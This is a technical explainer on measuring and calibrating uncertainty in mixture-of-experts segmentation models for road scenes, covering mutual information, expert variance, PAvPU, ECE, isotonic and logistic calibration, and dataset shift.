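**Experts can disagree because one of them is outside the domain it was trained on.** Suppose a city pavement is surfaced with dark asphalt. The highway expert, whose training data contained hardly any pavements, labels it as road. The city expert correctly labels it as pavement and gets most of the gate weight, so the mixture gives pavement a probability of 0.86. Expert variance and equal-weight mutual information are high even though the mixture is correct, while gate-weighted mutual information stays low.

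**Experts can agree because none of them has learned about the input or because they share a bias.** If both experts predict 0.5, mutual information and expert variance are zero. Predictive entropy is at its maximum, so it still indicates uncertainty, but it can't distinguish an ambiguous pixel from one the experts haven't learned to classify.

A shared bias is worse because it can make the experts agree on a wrong answer. Suppose thin snow covers a road and both experts mistake it for pale paving stones. If each gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95, every uncertainty score computed from their predictions is low. Such errors are plausible in practice because experts usually have a lot in common. The two experts in Pavlitska and colleagues' mixture have the same architecture, and both started from a network pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection.

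Young shows that training can make models agree even when they lack information needed to predict the label. In one experiment, a coin toss determined whether the label at a certain input would be 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the data given to the networks contained no information about the toss. The true mutual information between the toss and the label is 0.368 nats, the same as for the unfamiliar input in the table. Disagreement within groups of eight small networks started at 0.231 nats and fell to 0.00035 with training. Every network learned to predict 50–50, which is the best prediction over many tosses. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty faithfully would have had some members predicting 0.9 and others 0.1.

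These networks trained on many simulated rounds of the problem, unlike experts trained once on a fixed set of images. Young analyses a closer case, linear models with more parameters than training examples. How much these models disagree depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance between members, even on the same data.

A confident gate can hide disagreement between experts. At a motorway service area, the buildings and parked cars make the image look like a city street, so the gate gives the city expert a weight of 0.95. The highway expert correctly predicts that a strip of dark asphalt is road, but the city expert predicts pavement, and the mixture gives pavement a probability of 0.86.

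The numbers in this row are identical to those for the dark city pavement, where the mixture was right, so any formula that uses only the gate's weights and the experts' predictions gives the same result for both. Measuring how often the gate is right when the experts disagree requires labelled images.

### Conflict and ignorance

Mutual information has also drawn criticism as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in properly Bayesian models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues list properties that such a measure should have in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023). One is that it should reach its maximum when the learner is completely ignorant, which they represent by a uniform distribution over all possible class probabilities.

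Mutual information violates this property. For two classes, a learner who considers every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally plausible scores only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits of entropy count as aleatoric. A learner who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and finds both equally plausible, scores the maximum of 1 bit. Yet this second learner knows much more, since a single observed label would reveal which probability is correct. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

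Mutual information is higher when experts split between two extremes than when their predictions spread evenly over the same range. Two equally weighted experts that give pavement probabilities of 0 and 1 have a mutual information of 0.693 nats, while eleven experts spaced from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 have only 0.247. A mixture of two experts can't represent an even spread. Its two predictions can only be far apart or close together, and if both are 0.5, the mutual information is zero.

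How serious this is depends on the purpose. For an error warning, conflict between confident experts can be exactly what matters.

The aleatoric half of the split has problems too. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of the same datasets, from 1 to 100 per cent. The noise in the data stayed the same, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not have fallen much. In three of four experiments, it started high and fell as the training set grew. They attribute this to the average entropy being computed from the learner's own predictions, so a learner trained on little data also estimates the noise badly.

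### Do the two halves separate in practice?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested the split on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Twelve of these produce several predictions or a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula can divide their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If the parts measured different things, some images should have scored high on one and low on the other.

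This rarely happened on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 when both rank the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45, using a different way of dividing the uncertainty. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the score from a detector based on an input's distance from the training data. Low correlation is therefore possible on these images, and the entropy formula causes at least part of the overlap.

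None of the nineteen methods was a mixture of specialists. The two parts might correlate less in a mixture, because an expert can create disagreement on an unambiguous image outside its specialty. But a lower correlation for this reason would not make mutual information a better measure of what the mixture as a whole has yet to learn.

The benchmark also tested whether the scores could detect images distorted by noise, blur and similar effects. Other ways of summarising a method's predictions often worked better for this task than measures of disagreement, which theory recommends. Mucsányi and colleagues advise choosing a score for a specific task and testing it on that task.

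### Using a score without the interpretation

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues for defining uncertainty in terms of a decision. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, calculated with the model's probabilities. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy.

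Other losses give other measures of uncertainty. Suppose that braking for nothing has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for an obstacle has a loss of 100. Braking is the best action whether the probability of an obstacle is 0.05 or 0.95, but its expected loss is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The entropy is 0.199 in both cases, so it does not reflect this difference.

How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, how the model learns and which data it will get next. Mutual information then only estimates how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. The paper shows that this estimate can be very inaccurate when there is little data, even in simple models where the Bayesian calculation is exact.

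In the paper's active-learning experiments, however, choosing new training examples by mutual information led to better models than choosing them by predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The paper suggests that this is because mutual information more closely follows the short-run reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, which is what matters when picking the next few examples.

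Expert disagreement can also help flag likely errors, whether it comes from unfamiliar scenes, noise or a misplaced expert. A score can rank predictions by how doubtful they are as long as it is generally higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Suppose a mixture is wrong on 20 per cent of the pixels in the top tenth by expert variance and on 2 per cent of the rest. Checking that tenth would find more than half of all the errors.

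This defence is limited because the ranking depends on the mix of cases in the test data, which can change. If the car moves to a city with many dark asphalt pavements, more of the high values of expert variance will be false alarms. A team also still has to interpret a high score to decide what to do about it, since the remedy might be more images of the same kind, images from elsewhere or a better gate.

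### What would make an epistemic estimate verifiable

The size of an epistemic estimate can be tested, but not with ordinary labelled data alone. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The scans to which the model gives a 50 per cent probability may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" and half are "no" in both cases, so the model is calibrated either way.

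If two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree about half the time when the scans are ambiguous and always agree when every scan is clear-cut, so comparing their labels distinguishes the two cases.

Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a requirement called higher-order calibration. It applies to models that output a weighted set of class distributions, as ensembles do. In a mixture, the experts provide the distributions and the gate provides the weights. A model passes if, among all inputs that get the same weighted set, the true label distributions occur in the proportions given by the weights.

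For the unfamiliar input in the table, the experts give pavement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with equal weights. Higher-order calibration would require that, among all pixels with this output, half have a true pavement probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. Two independent annotators should then disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of these pixels. A rate near 50 per cent would mean the pixels are ambiguous and it is wrong to read the experts' conflict as missing knowledge. A rate near zero would mean the pixels are clearer than either expert's prediction suggests.

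If a model meets the requirement, the average entropy of its distributions equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the group. Mutual information also then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the inputs' true label distributions from the group's mean, so it measures how much those distributions differ among inputs the model has failed to tell apart. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the data arise or require the experts to be samples from a posterior.

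The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of uncertainty. For two classes, two labels per input are enough to estimate 4p(1 − p), an alternative to Shannon entropy that equals twice the rate at which two annotators disagree, but Shannon entropy itself needs more. In general, the error from having only k labels per input shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

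Ahdritz and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with at least 50 human labels each. They used half of the images to correct a classifier's uncertainty estimates and the other half to check them. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and going beyond two labels clearly helped. To have enough images in each group, they had to group images with similar rather than identical predictions.

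Collecting several labels for the same input is expensive, and some outcomes, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once. The guarantee holds on average over a group of inputs, not for each input. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether it can be used to detect inputs from outside the training distribution.

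## Turning a raw score into a probability and testing it

In the pavement example, the mixture gave probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, with a predictive entropy of 0.619 nats and an expert variance of 0.142. If the mixture's output is calibrated, the label "pavement" is wrong on 31 per cent of such pixels. The entropy and variance are not probabilities of error, so they should not be read as error rates of 62 and 14 per cent.

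Entropy doesn't even determine the chance of error. If a pixel has 38 possible classes, and one has a probability of 0.91 while the other 37 share the rest equally, its entropy is also about 0.62 nats, but its chance of error is 9 per cent. Expert variance for one class can't exceed 0.5 in a mixture of two experts, so if it were read as the probability of an error, it could never be higher than even odds.

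Mutual information has the same problem. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, computed it from repeated dropout passes of language models answering maths questions. They call it "an uncertainty score rather than a probability of correctness" and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with a fixed decreasing function. However, answers with a converted score of 0.8 are not guaranteed to be correct 80 per cent of the time.

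Ranking and calibration need separate tests, because a score can put errors above correct predictions without stating the right probabilities, and the reverse.

In a hypothetical example, a mixture makes 1,000 predictions and gets 70 wrong. Its mutual information is close to zero for every prediction, as happens when the gate gives one expert nearly all the weight.

| Band | Predictions | Mutual information | Errors | Error rate |
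|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 800 | about 0.0005 | 8 | 1% |
| Middle scores | 150 | about 0.004 | 18 | 12% |
| Highest scores | 50 | about 0.02 | 44 | 88% |

### Testing the ranking

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs of one error and one correct prediction. If the order within each band is random, the error has the higher score in about 59,400 of them, so the AUROC is 0.91.

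AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at the threshold a team will use. It also depends on which errors a model makes. A better model that no longer makes obvious mistakes may have a lower AUROC, because its remaining errors are harder to spot.

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed three measures for a single threshold. Predictions with scores above it count as uncertain and the rest as certain. Crossing this with accurate and inaccurate gives four counts: n_ac for accurate and certain, n_au for accurate and uncertain, n_ic for inaccurate and certain, and n_iu for inaccurate and uncertain. The measures are

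p(accurate|certain) = n_ac / (n_ac + n_ic)

p(uncertain|inaccurate) = n_iu / (n_ic + n_iu)

PAvPU = (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_au + n_ic + n_iu)

PAvPU stands for patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty. Mukhoti and Gal count patches, which are small squares of pixels, instead of single pixels because uncertain pixels come in clusters. In their experiments, a patch was 4 × 4 pixels. It counted as accurate if more than 50 per cent of its pixels were classified correctly, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the average for the validation images.

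The same formulas work for single predictions. In the example, the threshold can fall above or below the middle band, or above every score.

| Predictions flagged as uncertain | p(accurate\|certain) | p(uncertain\|inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.930 | 0 | 0.930 |
| Highest 50 | 0.973 | 0.629 | 0.968 |
| Highest 200 | 0.990 | 0.886 | 0.854 |

Flagging 200 predictions catches 62 of the 70 errors but gives a lower PAvPU than flagging nothing. This is because PAvPU weights false alarms and missed errors equally, and 138 of the 200 flags are false alarms. For a car that slows down when a prediction is flagged, a missed error may be far worse than a false alarm.

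Mukhoti and Gal's own results show that an uncertainty score with a higher PAvPU can miss more errors. For a road-scene network with Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information had a PAvPU of 0.827 and predictive entropy had 0.786. But mutual information flagged only 67 per cent of the inaccurate patches, while predictive entropy flagged 90 per cent, so mutual information missed about three times as many.

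Chance agreement also raises PAvPU. Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that if the model is accurate, even random scores produce many patches that are both accurate and certain. Flagging 50 of the 1,000 predictions at random would give an expected PAvPU of 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887. They propose the PAvPU surplus, which subtracts this chance level from PAvPU and divides by the standard deviation of accuracy to make models with different error rates easier to compare. In the example, the surplus is 0.32 for 50 flags and 0.38 for 200, which reverses PAvPU's ordering.

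The correction matters most at the edges of objects. When Ma, Rai and colleagues tested two networks on street scenes, patches containing several classes had a PAvPU of about 0.85, higher than patches of any single class. But their surplus was slightly below zero, so the uncertainty scores for these patches were no better than random flags. The researchers also recommend reporting results separately for each class, because rare classes such as pedestrians tend to have much higher uncertainty than roads, and a single threshold can end up mostly separating common classes from rare ones.

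The area under the PAvPU curve is the average PAvPU as the threshold moves from the lowest score to the highest, so it doesn't require choosing one threshold. In the example, with evenly spaced thresholds, the area is about 0.95. Most of the threshold range lies between 0.004 and 0.02, where only the top 50 predictions count as uncertain, so the area mainly reflects the PAvPU with those 50 flagged.

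### Testing the probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of predictions. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, often 15, and puts each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. With n predictions in total and n_m in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

where acc(m) is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf(m) is their average confidence. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest of the gaps |acc(m) − conf(m)|, however few predictions the bin contains.

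The Brier score needs no bins. For a stated error probability q, it is the average of (q − e)², where e is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. For a full class distribution, the usual version sums the squared differences between each class probability and the true label, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An error with a stated probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, and one with a stated probability of zero makes NLL infinite.

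A low ECE doesn't make a forecast useful, as with the model that gives every patient the same 10 per cent chance of disease. In the example, assigning a 7 per cent chance of error to all 1,000 predictions would bring ECE and MCE to zero without showing which predictions are doubtful.

The Brier score and NLL detect this because they are proper scoring rules, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Both combine calibration error with refinement error, the loss that remains because the forecast doesn't fully separate errors from correct answers. The constant forecast has no calibration error, so its Brier score of 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065 is all refinement error.

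Trained networks with similar calibration can also differ in how well they flag errors. Mukhoti and Gal calibrated three versions of one segmentation network to ECEs between 0.016 and 0.018. At a threshold equal to the average predictive entropy, the version without dropout flagged 71 per cent of its inaccurate patches, while the two dropout versions flagged 90 and 91 per cent.

### What rescaling changes

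Someone who multiplies every score by ten, or takes its square root, hasn't added any information. Some of the measures change anyway.

| Measure | Scores multiplied by a positive constant | Another strictly increasing function |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Same | Same |
| Conditional probabilities and PAvPU, threshold at a fixed percentile | Same | Same |
| Conditional probabilities and PAvPU, threshold at the average score | Same | Can change |
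| Area under the PAvPU curve, evenly spaced thresholds | Same | Can change |
| ECE, MCE, Brier score, NLL | Can change | Can change |

When scores are transformed, a fixed threshold such as 0.01 has to be transformed the same way, or all the measures that depend on it can change. In the example, taking the square root of mutual information keeps the same ranking of predictions, but the area under the PAvPU curve falls from 0.95 to 0.93. If the areas for two scores differ by that much, the difference may come only from the scores' scales, a problem that percentile thresholds remove.

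### When everything lands in one bin

Computing ECE requires a confidence for each prediction, which mutual information doesn't provide. One minus the score is a poor substitute. In the example, it gives confidences of about 0.9995, 0.996 and 0.98. With 15 bins, the top bin covers everything above 0.933, so all 1,000 predictions fall in it.

The average confidence is 0.998 and the accuracy is 0.93, so ECE is 0.068. MCE is also 0.068, because there is only one gap. The Brier score is about 0.068 too, because each of the 70 errors has a stated error probability near 0 and contributes almost 1, while each correct prediction contributes almost nothing. All three metrics are close to the 7 per cent error rate, and slightly below it because the confidences are just below 1. Shuffling the scores among the predictions would hardly change these metrics but would reduce the AUROC from 0.91 to about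 0.5.

This happens in published work as well. Ma, Schell and colleagues used the average probability of the answer tokens as confidence. One of the models they tested, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, answered 95.8 per cent of a set of school maths problems correctly, and its ECE and MCE were both 0.042, exactly its error rate. On a harder set, its accuracy was 81 per cent and both values were 0.190. Pavlitska and colleagues report an ECE, MCE and Brier score of 0.071 each for the mutual information of a two-member ensemble, which fits this pattern.

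If ECE, MCE and Brier score are equal and all close to the error rate, the test has probably measured little besides accuracy. A histogram of the confidences would confirm this. More bins would help only if they were narrow enough to separate a confidence of 0.98 from one of 0.996, and even then ECE would mostly reflect the scale of the scores.

That scale is easy to manipulate. Multiplying the example's scores by 30 gives error probabilities of 0.015, 0.12 and 0.6. ECE falls from 0.068 to 0.018 without any change in the ranking. But MCE rises to 0.28, because the top band has an error rate of 88 per cent and a predicted error probability of only 60 per cent. The only justification for using 30 is that it happens to work on these data. It is better to estimate the whole relationship between score and error rate.

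### Fitting error rates to the scores

Converting the score into a probability requires labelled data that was not used to train the experts or the gate. Suppose the 1,000 predictions in the table come from such a calibration set. The simplest fit assigns each score band its observed error rate, so a new prediction with a score near 0.0005 gets an error probability of 1 per cent, one near 0.004 gets 12 per cent and one near 0.02 gets 88 per cent.

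The fitted rates match the calibration set by construction, so they need testing on different labelled data. The results below assume a second set of 1,000 predictions, with the same counts in each band as the calibration set.

| Stated chance of error | ECE | MCE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mutual information | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.333 | 0.91 |
| 7% for every prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.254 | 0.50 |
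| Fitted: 1%, 12%, 88% | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.118 | 0.91 |

The raw score ranks errors well, but when used as a probability it does worse than the constant forecast on both the Brier score and NLL. Fitting lowers the Brier score by 0.039, and 0.037 of that comes from the top 50 predictions, where the predicted chance of error rises from 2 to 88 per cent. The Brier score of 0.029 that remains after fitting is refinement error, which relabelling the bands cannot remove. Lowering it requires a score that better separates errors from correct predictions.

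**Isotonic regression** chooses the bands from the data. It sorts the calibration predictions by score and codes each outcome as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. It then finds the non-decreasing step function closest to those outcomes in squared distance. An algorithm can do this by merging neighbouring groups whose error rates are in the wrong order. For example, if the lower half of the 800 lowest scores had 5 errors and the upper half had 3, their error rates would be 1.25 and 0.75 per cent. Because the fitted rate cannot fall as the score rises, the algorithm would merge the two halves into one group with a rate of 1 per cent.

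Isotonic regression depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives the same fitted rates for mutual information and its square root. It is weakest at the ends of the score range. If the 8 errors are scattered at random among the 800 lowest scores, about 90 correct predictions will come before the first error on average. Isotonic regression gives these an error probability of exactly zero, and one later error in the same score range makes NLL infinite. A minimum group size, or a floor on the error probability such as 0.1 per cent, prevents this.

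*Beyond ECE* (2026) tested the effect on 15 datasets with a tree-based classifier. The paper classes a result as risky if, roughly, too much confidence falls on wrong predictions. The classifier's results were risky on 6 datasets without calibration and 3 with logistic calibration, but on 11 with isotonic regression, even though that method is effective at lowering ECE.

**Logistic regression**, known in this use as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

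P(error|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s is the score, and a and b are the values that minimise NLL on the calibration set. If a is positive, the curve is strictly increasing, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Isotonic regression can change the ranking by creating ties, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes. A negative a means that errors had lower scores than correct predictions, which is a reason to investigate the score before using it.

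Unlike isotonic regression, a logistic fit depends on the scale of the score. Mutual information in the example spans a factor of 40, so its logarithm is a more sensible input. Even then, the fitted error rates are 0.5, 18 and 79 per cent, while the observed rates are 1, 12 and 88 per cent, because the curve is too simple to pass through all three. It predicts only 4 errors in the lowest band, where there were 8. That band matters most to a team that wants to act on the safest predictions without review, so the team should compare the fitted and observed rates there.

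*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence on which kind of fit to prefer. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, smooth functions generally achieved better Brier scores than functions with steps. Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with straight lines, and binning methods often lowered ECE while making the predictions worse overall. For two-class problems, logistic regression on the log-odds was among the three best methods, but logistic regression on the probabilities themselves made some models worse. These experiments calibrated the class probabilities of ordinary classifiers, so the ranking applies to disagreement scores only by analogy. It is still a good reason to try a logistic curve first and use isotonic regression to check the curve's shape.

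A fitted error rate also does not show why the predictions are wrong. Testing whether mutual information measures missing knowledge requires higher-order calibration, which uses several labels per input.

### Temperature scaling of the mixture's output

A mixture of classifiers already produces class probabilities, and one minus the largest of them is its estimate of the chance of error. Temperature scaling corrects these probabilities by dividing the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Values of T above 1 make the distribution flatter. When Guo and colleagues tested it on one dataset with 100 image classes, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0 per cent.

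A mixture that averages probabilities has no logits for its combined output. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the probabilities are enough:

p_T(c|x) = p(c|x)^(1/T) / Σ_k p(k|x)^(1/T)

With T = 2, the mixture's output of (0.69, 0.31) becomes (0.60, 0.40). The most likely class stays the same for every T, so accuracy doesn't change.

With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one pixel has probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and another has (0.52, 0.24, 0.24). The second pixel has the higher confidence at T = 1, but at T = 2 its confidence is 0.42 and the first pixel's is 0.47, because flattening lowers the top probability more when several other classes have moderate probabilities. AUROC can therefore shift a little.

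The usual way to choose T is to minimise NLL on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this has a single solution as long as the set contains at least one error and the predictions are not all ties. If the set contains no errors, NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the "calibrated" probability of every predicted label approaches 1. This is dangerous when the set has no errors only because it is small. One safeguard they suggest is to restrict T to 1 or more, so that scaling can't make the model more confident.

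Temperature scaling doesn't use the disagreement between the experts. Suppose both experts give pavement a probability of 0.69 at one pixel, while at another they give 0.9 and 0.2 with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The mixture's probability is 0.69 at both pixels, so temperature scaling gives them the same corrected confidence. A logistic regression can use both the log-odds of the mixture's confidence and a disagreement score such as expert variance. Comparing its Brier score on fresh data with that of a regression on confidence alone shows whether disagreement adds information about errors that the mixture's confidence doesn't already contain.

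### How much labelled data the fit needs

The number of errors in the calibration set matters more than the number of predictions. The fitted rates in the example have these 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions:

| Band | Errors | Fitted error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 8 of 800 | 1% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Middle scores | 18 of 150 | 12% | 8% to 18% |
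| Highest scores | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |

The lowest band has by far the most predictions, but its true error rate could plausibly be half or double the estimate. Even if a band of 100 predictions contains no errors, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Showing that a band is safe therefore takes many more labels than showing that another band is dangerous.

Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough to improve ECE substantially, but the models they studied made many mistakes. One model answered only 35 per cent of the questions in the hardest dataset correctly, so a random sample of 50 contains about 32 errors. A mixture with an error rate of 7 per cent would make 3 or 4 errors in 50 predictions, probably none of them in the lowest band. The researchers saw the same effect in their own data, where calibration needed fewer examples on the hard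 dataset than on the easier ones. They suggest including more errors in the calibration set. This helps to find the shape of the curve, but the fitted error rates will be too high unless the team reweights the sample.

In segmentation, the pixel count overstates how much data there is, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. A million labelled pixels from 20 images contain much less information than a million independent ones. The calibration and test sets should come from different images, and preferably from different drives, because otherwise nearly identical pixels will appear in both.

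Small test sets also distort ECE. If the fitted rates of 1, 12 and 88 per cent were exactly right, a fresh sample of 1,000 predictions would still have an ECE of about 0.007 on average, because the observed frequencies vary by chance. Differences of that size between two methods mean little without a confidence interval.

### When the fitted rates stop being true

A fitted map stays accurate only if a given score keeps the same error rate. Suppose the car moves to a city where pavements have the same dark asphalt as roads, and both experts label the pavements as road. Their agreement keeps mutual information low, so the new errors fall in the lowest band. The true error rate in that band rises from 1 to 5 per cent, while the error rates in the other bands and the number of predictions in each band stay the same.

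The map still assigns those 800 predictions an error probability of 1 per cent, but they now contain 40 errors instead of 8, which raises the total from 70 to 102. ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and MCE is 0.04. Both are lower than they were for the raw score before any fitting, so they may look acceptable, even though the predictions rated safest are wrong five times as often as stated. The Brier score shows the problem more clearly because it roughly doubles, from 0.029 to 0.060.

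Refitting the map on labels from the new city would correct the stated rate to 5 per cent, but it would lower the Brier score only to 0.059, because the main problem is that the score now ranks predictions less accurately. AUROC has dropped from 0.91 to 0.76, and no increasing function of the score can raise it. Monitoring the scores wouldn't reveal the problem because their distribution hasn't changed. Detecting it requires new labels, including labels for predictions with low scores.

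Experiments confirm that a map fitted on one task or model can work badly on another. Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to a Llama model's answers on hard maths problems and applied it to the same model's answers on easier ones. ECE rose by 0.19 compared with no calibration. A map fitted on the easier problems and applied to the hard ones reduced ECE by 0.21. Applying a map from a Qwen model to the Llama model on the same easier problems increased ECE by 0.46. A team that replaces an expert or retrains the gate should therefore fit the map again, even if the task is unchanged. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed error rate, has the same problem because its standard guarantee also assumes that calibration data and new data are alike.

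In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for calibration methods that work better when the images change. They tested methods on eight image tasks with realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners or different geographic regions. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures, equal to about a tenth of the calibration set, improved calibration on the changed images but worsened it on familiar ones in several datasets.

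For ensembles of three models, the texture pictures often did harm. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging gave lower ECE on changed images than scaling the average afterwards, but scaling the average was better on most of the familiar test sets. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged their models with equal weights, so the result may not hold for a gated mixture, where calibrated experts can still combine into a miscalibrated output. A team with labelled examples from both changed and familiar conditions can try both orders on its own data.

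## Tests on road scenes

A research group in Karlsruhe has run the most direct tests of these scores, all on images from car cameras. In 2020 the group used expert disagreement to look for image regions that are hard to segment. In 2025 it computed all four scores from a similar mixture and compared them with an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout.

### Where the experts disagreed in 2020

Pavlitskaya and colleagues wanted a segmentation model whose decisions engineers could trace. They hand-sorted 31,283 images from A2D2, Audi's dataset of driving images, into urban, highway and "ambiguous" scenes. They trained one expert on the urban images and the other on the highway images. They trained neither expert on the ambiguous images, which they used to test the model on unfamiliar scenes.

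For each pixel, the researchers compared the two experts' labels with the mixture's. They called the pixel a perfect case if all three agreed, a normal case if the mixture's label matched only one expert's, and a critical case if it matched neither. In images with many critical pixels, these pixels tended to lie in blurred or overexposed areas. The idea of using the disagreement as a warning comes from this observation, but the evidence was slight. The researchers judged a handful of images by eye and wrote that the connection needed more investigation. Critical pixels were also too rare to mark more than a small part of a model's errors.

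Ordinary disagreement between the experts was much more common, and its pattern is less encouraging. The table shows how often it occurred with the simple gate, along with each expert's mean intersection over union (mIoU), a measure of segmentation accuracy. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes.

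| Test images | Pixels where the experts disagree | Highway expert, mIoU | Urban expert, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3.8% | 0.769 | 0.617 |
| Ambiguous (unfamiliar) | 4.7% | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| Urban | 27.9% | 0.367 | 0.713 |

The experts disagreed about six times as often on familiar urban images as on unfamiliar ones, probably because the highway expert does very badly in cities. The mixture's label matched the urban expert's on nearly all of the disputed urban pixels, so many warnings based on this disagreement would probably be false alarms.

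A second experiment split the images by the ratio of sky to drivable surface, with one expert trained on high-ratio images and the other on low-ratio images. The experts disagreed on 6.8 per cent of pixels in high-ratio images and 8.6 per cent in low-ratio images, but on only 5.5 per cent in the medium-ratio images that neither had trained on. In both experiments, the unfamiliar images fell between the two experts' specialities, and the experts were not especially likely to disagree about them.

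### The 2025 mixture and its rivals

In the 2025 study, Pavlitska and colleagues used two DeepLabv3+ experts, again one urban and one highway, and trained a gate on both kinds of image. They compared simple and class-wise gates, each with and without an extra convolutional layer after the weighted sum. The familiar test set had 2,842 highway and urban images, and the unfamiliar one had 1,421 ambiguous images.

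The researchers compared the mixtures with an equal-weight average of the same two experts and with a single Monte Carlo dropout network trained on the combined highway and urban images. The dropout network made two passes per image, to match the two experts in the mixture. The researchers tried up to 20 passes and found no improvement in calibration. Higher dropout rates improved calibration but made the segmentation less accurate, so they kept the architecture's usual rate of 0.1.

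The equal-weight average was a weak baseline. Pavlitska and colleagues had measured these models in their 2024 work on adversarial attacks. On the familiar images without any attack, the urban expert had an mIoU of 0.425 and the highway expert only 0.205. Averaging them gave 0.342, which was worse than using the urban expert alone. Taking the larger of the two experts' probabilities for each class gave 0.408. The four mixtures scored between 0.429 and 0.444, and the single network scored 0.394. All these values are far below those of 2020, at least partly because the newer models distinguish all 38 of the dataset's classes, which the earlier experiments had merged into 11.

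Comparing this mixture with this average therefore mostly tests the gate, because the gate can leave out the highway expert in a city while the average always includes it. If the mixture has better uncertainty scores, this may be because its predictions are better, so the result would not show that specialists in general give a more useful signal than ensemble members.

### Familiar and ambiguous scenes

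Pavlitska and colleagues found that the mixtures had better ECE, Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) than both rivals on the ambiguous images, but not better maximum calibration error (MCE). Predictive entropy gave the most consistent advantage. Mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance did worst on both familiar and ambiguous images. Stacked and gate-weighted versions of the scores differed little. Class-wise gates were slightly better calibrated than simple ones, mainly on MCE and NLL.

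Predictive entropy depends less on disagreement than the other two scores do. With gate weights, it is the entropy of the mixture's output, which any classifier can provide. Mutual information and expert variance, which respond directly to differences between the experts, did worse. The best calibration result in the study therefore reflects well on mixtures as classifiers, but gives little support to the idea that their uncertainty estimates are good because of disagreement.

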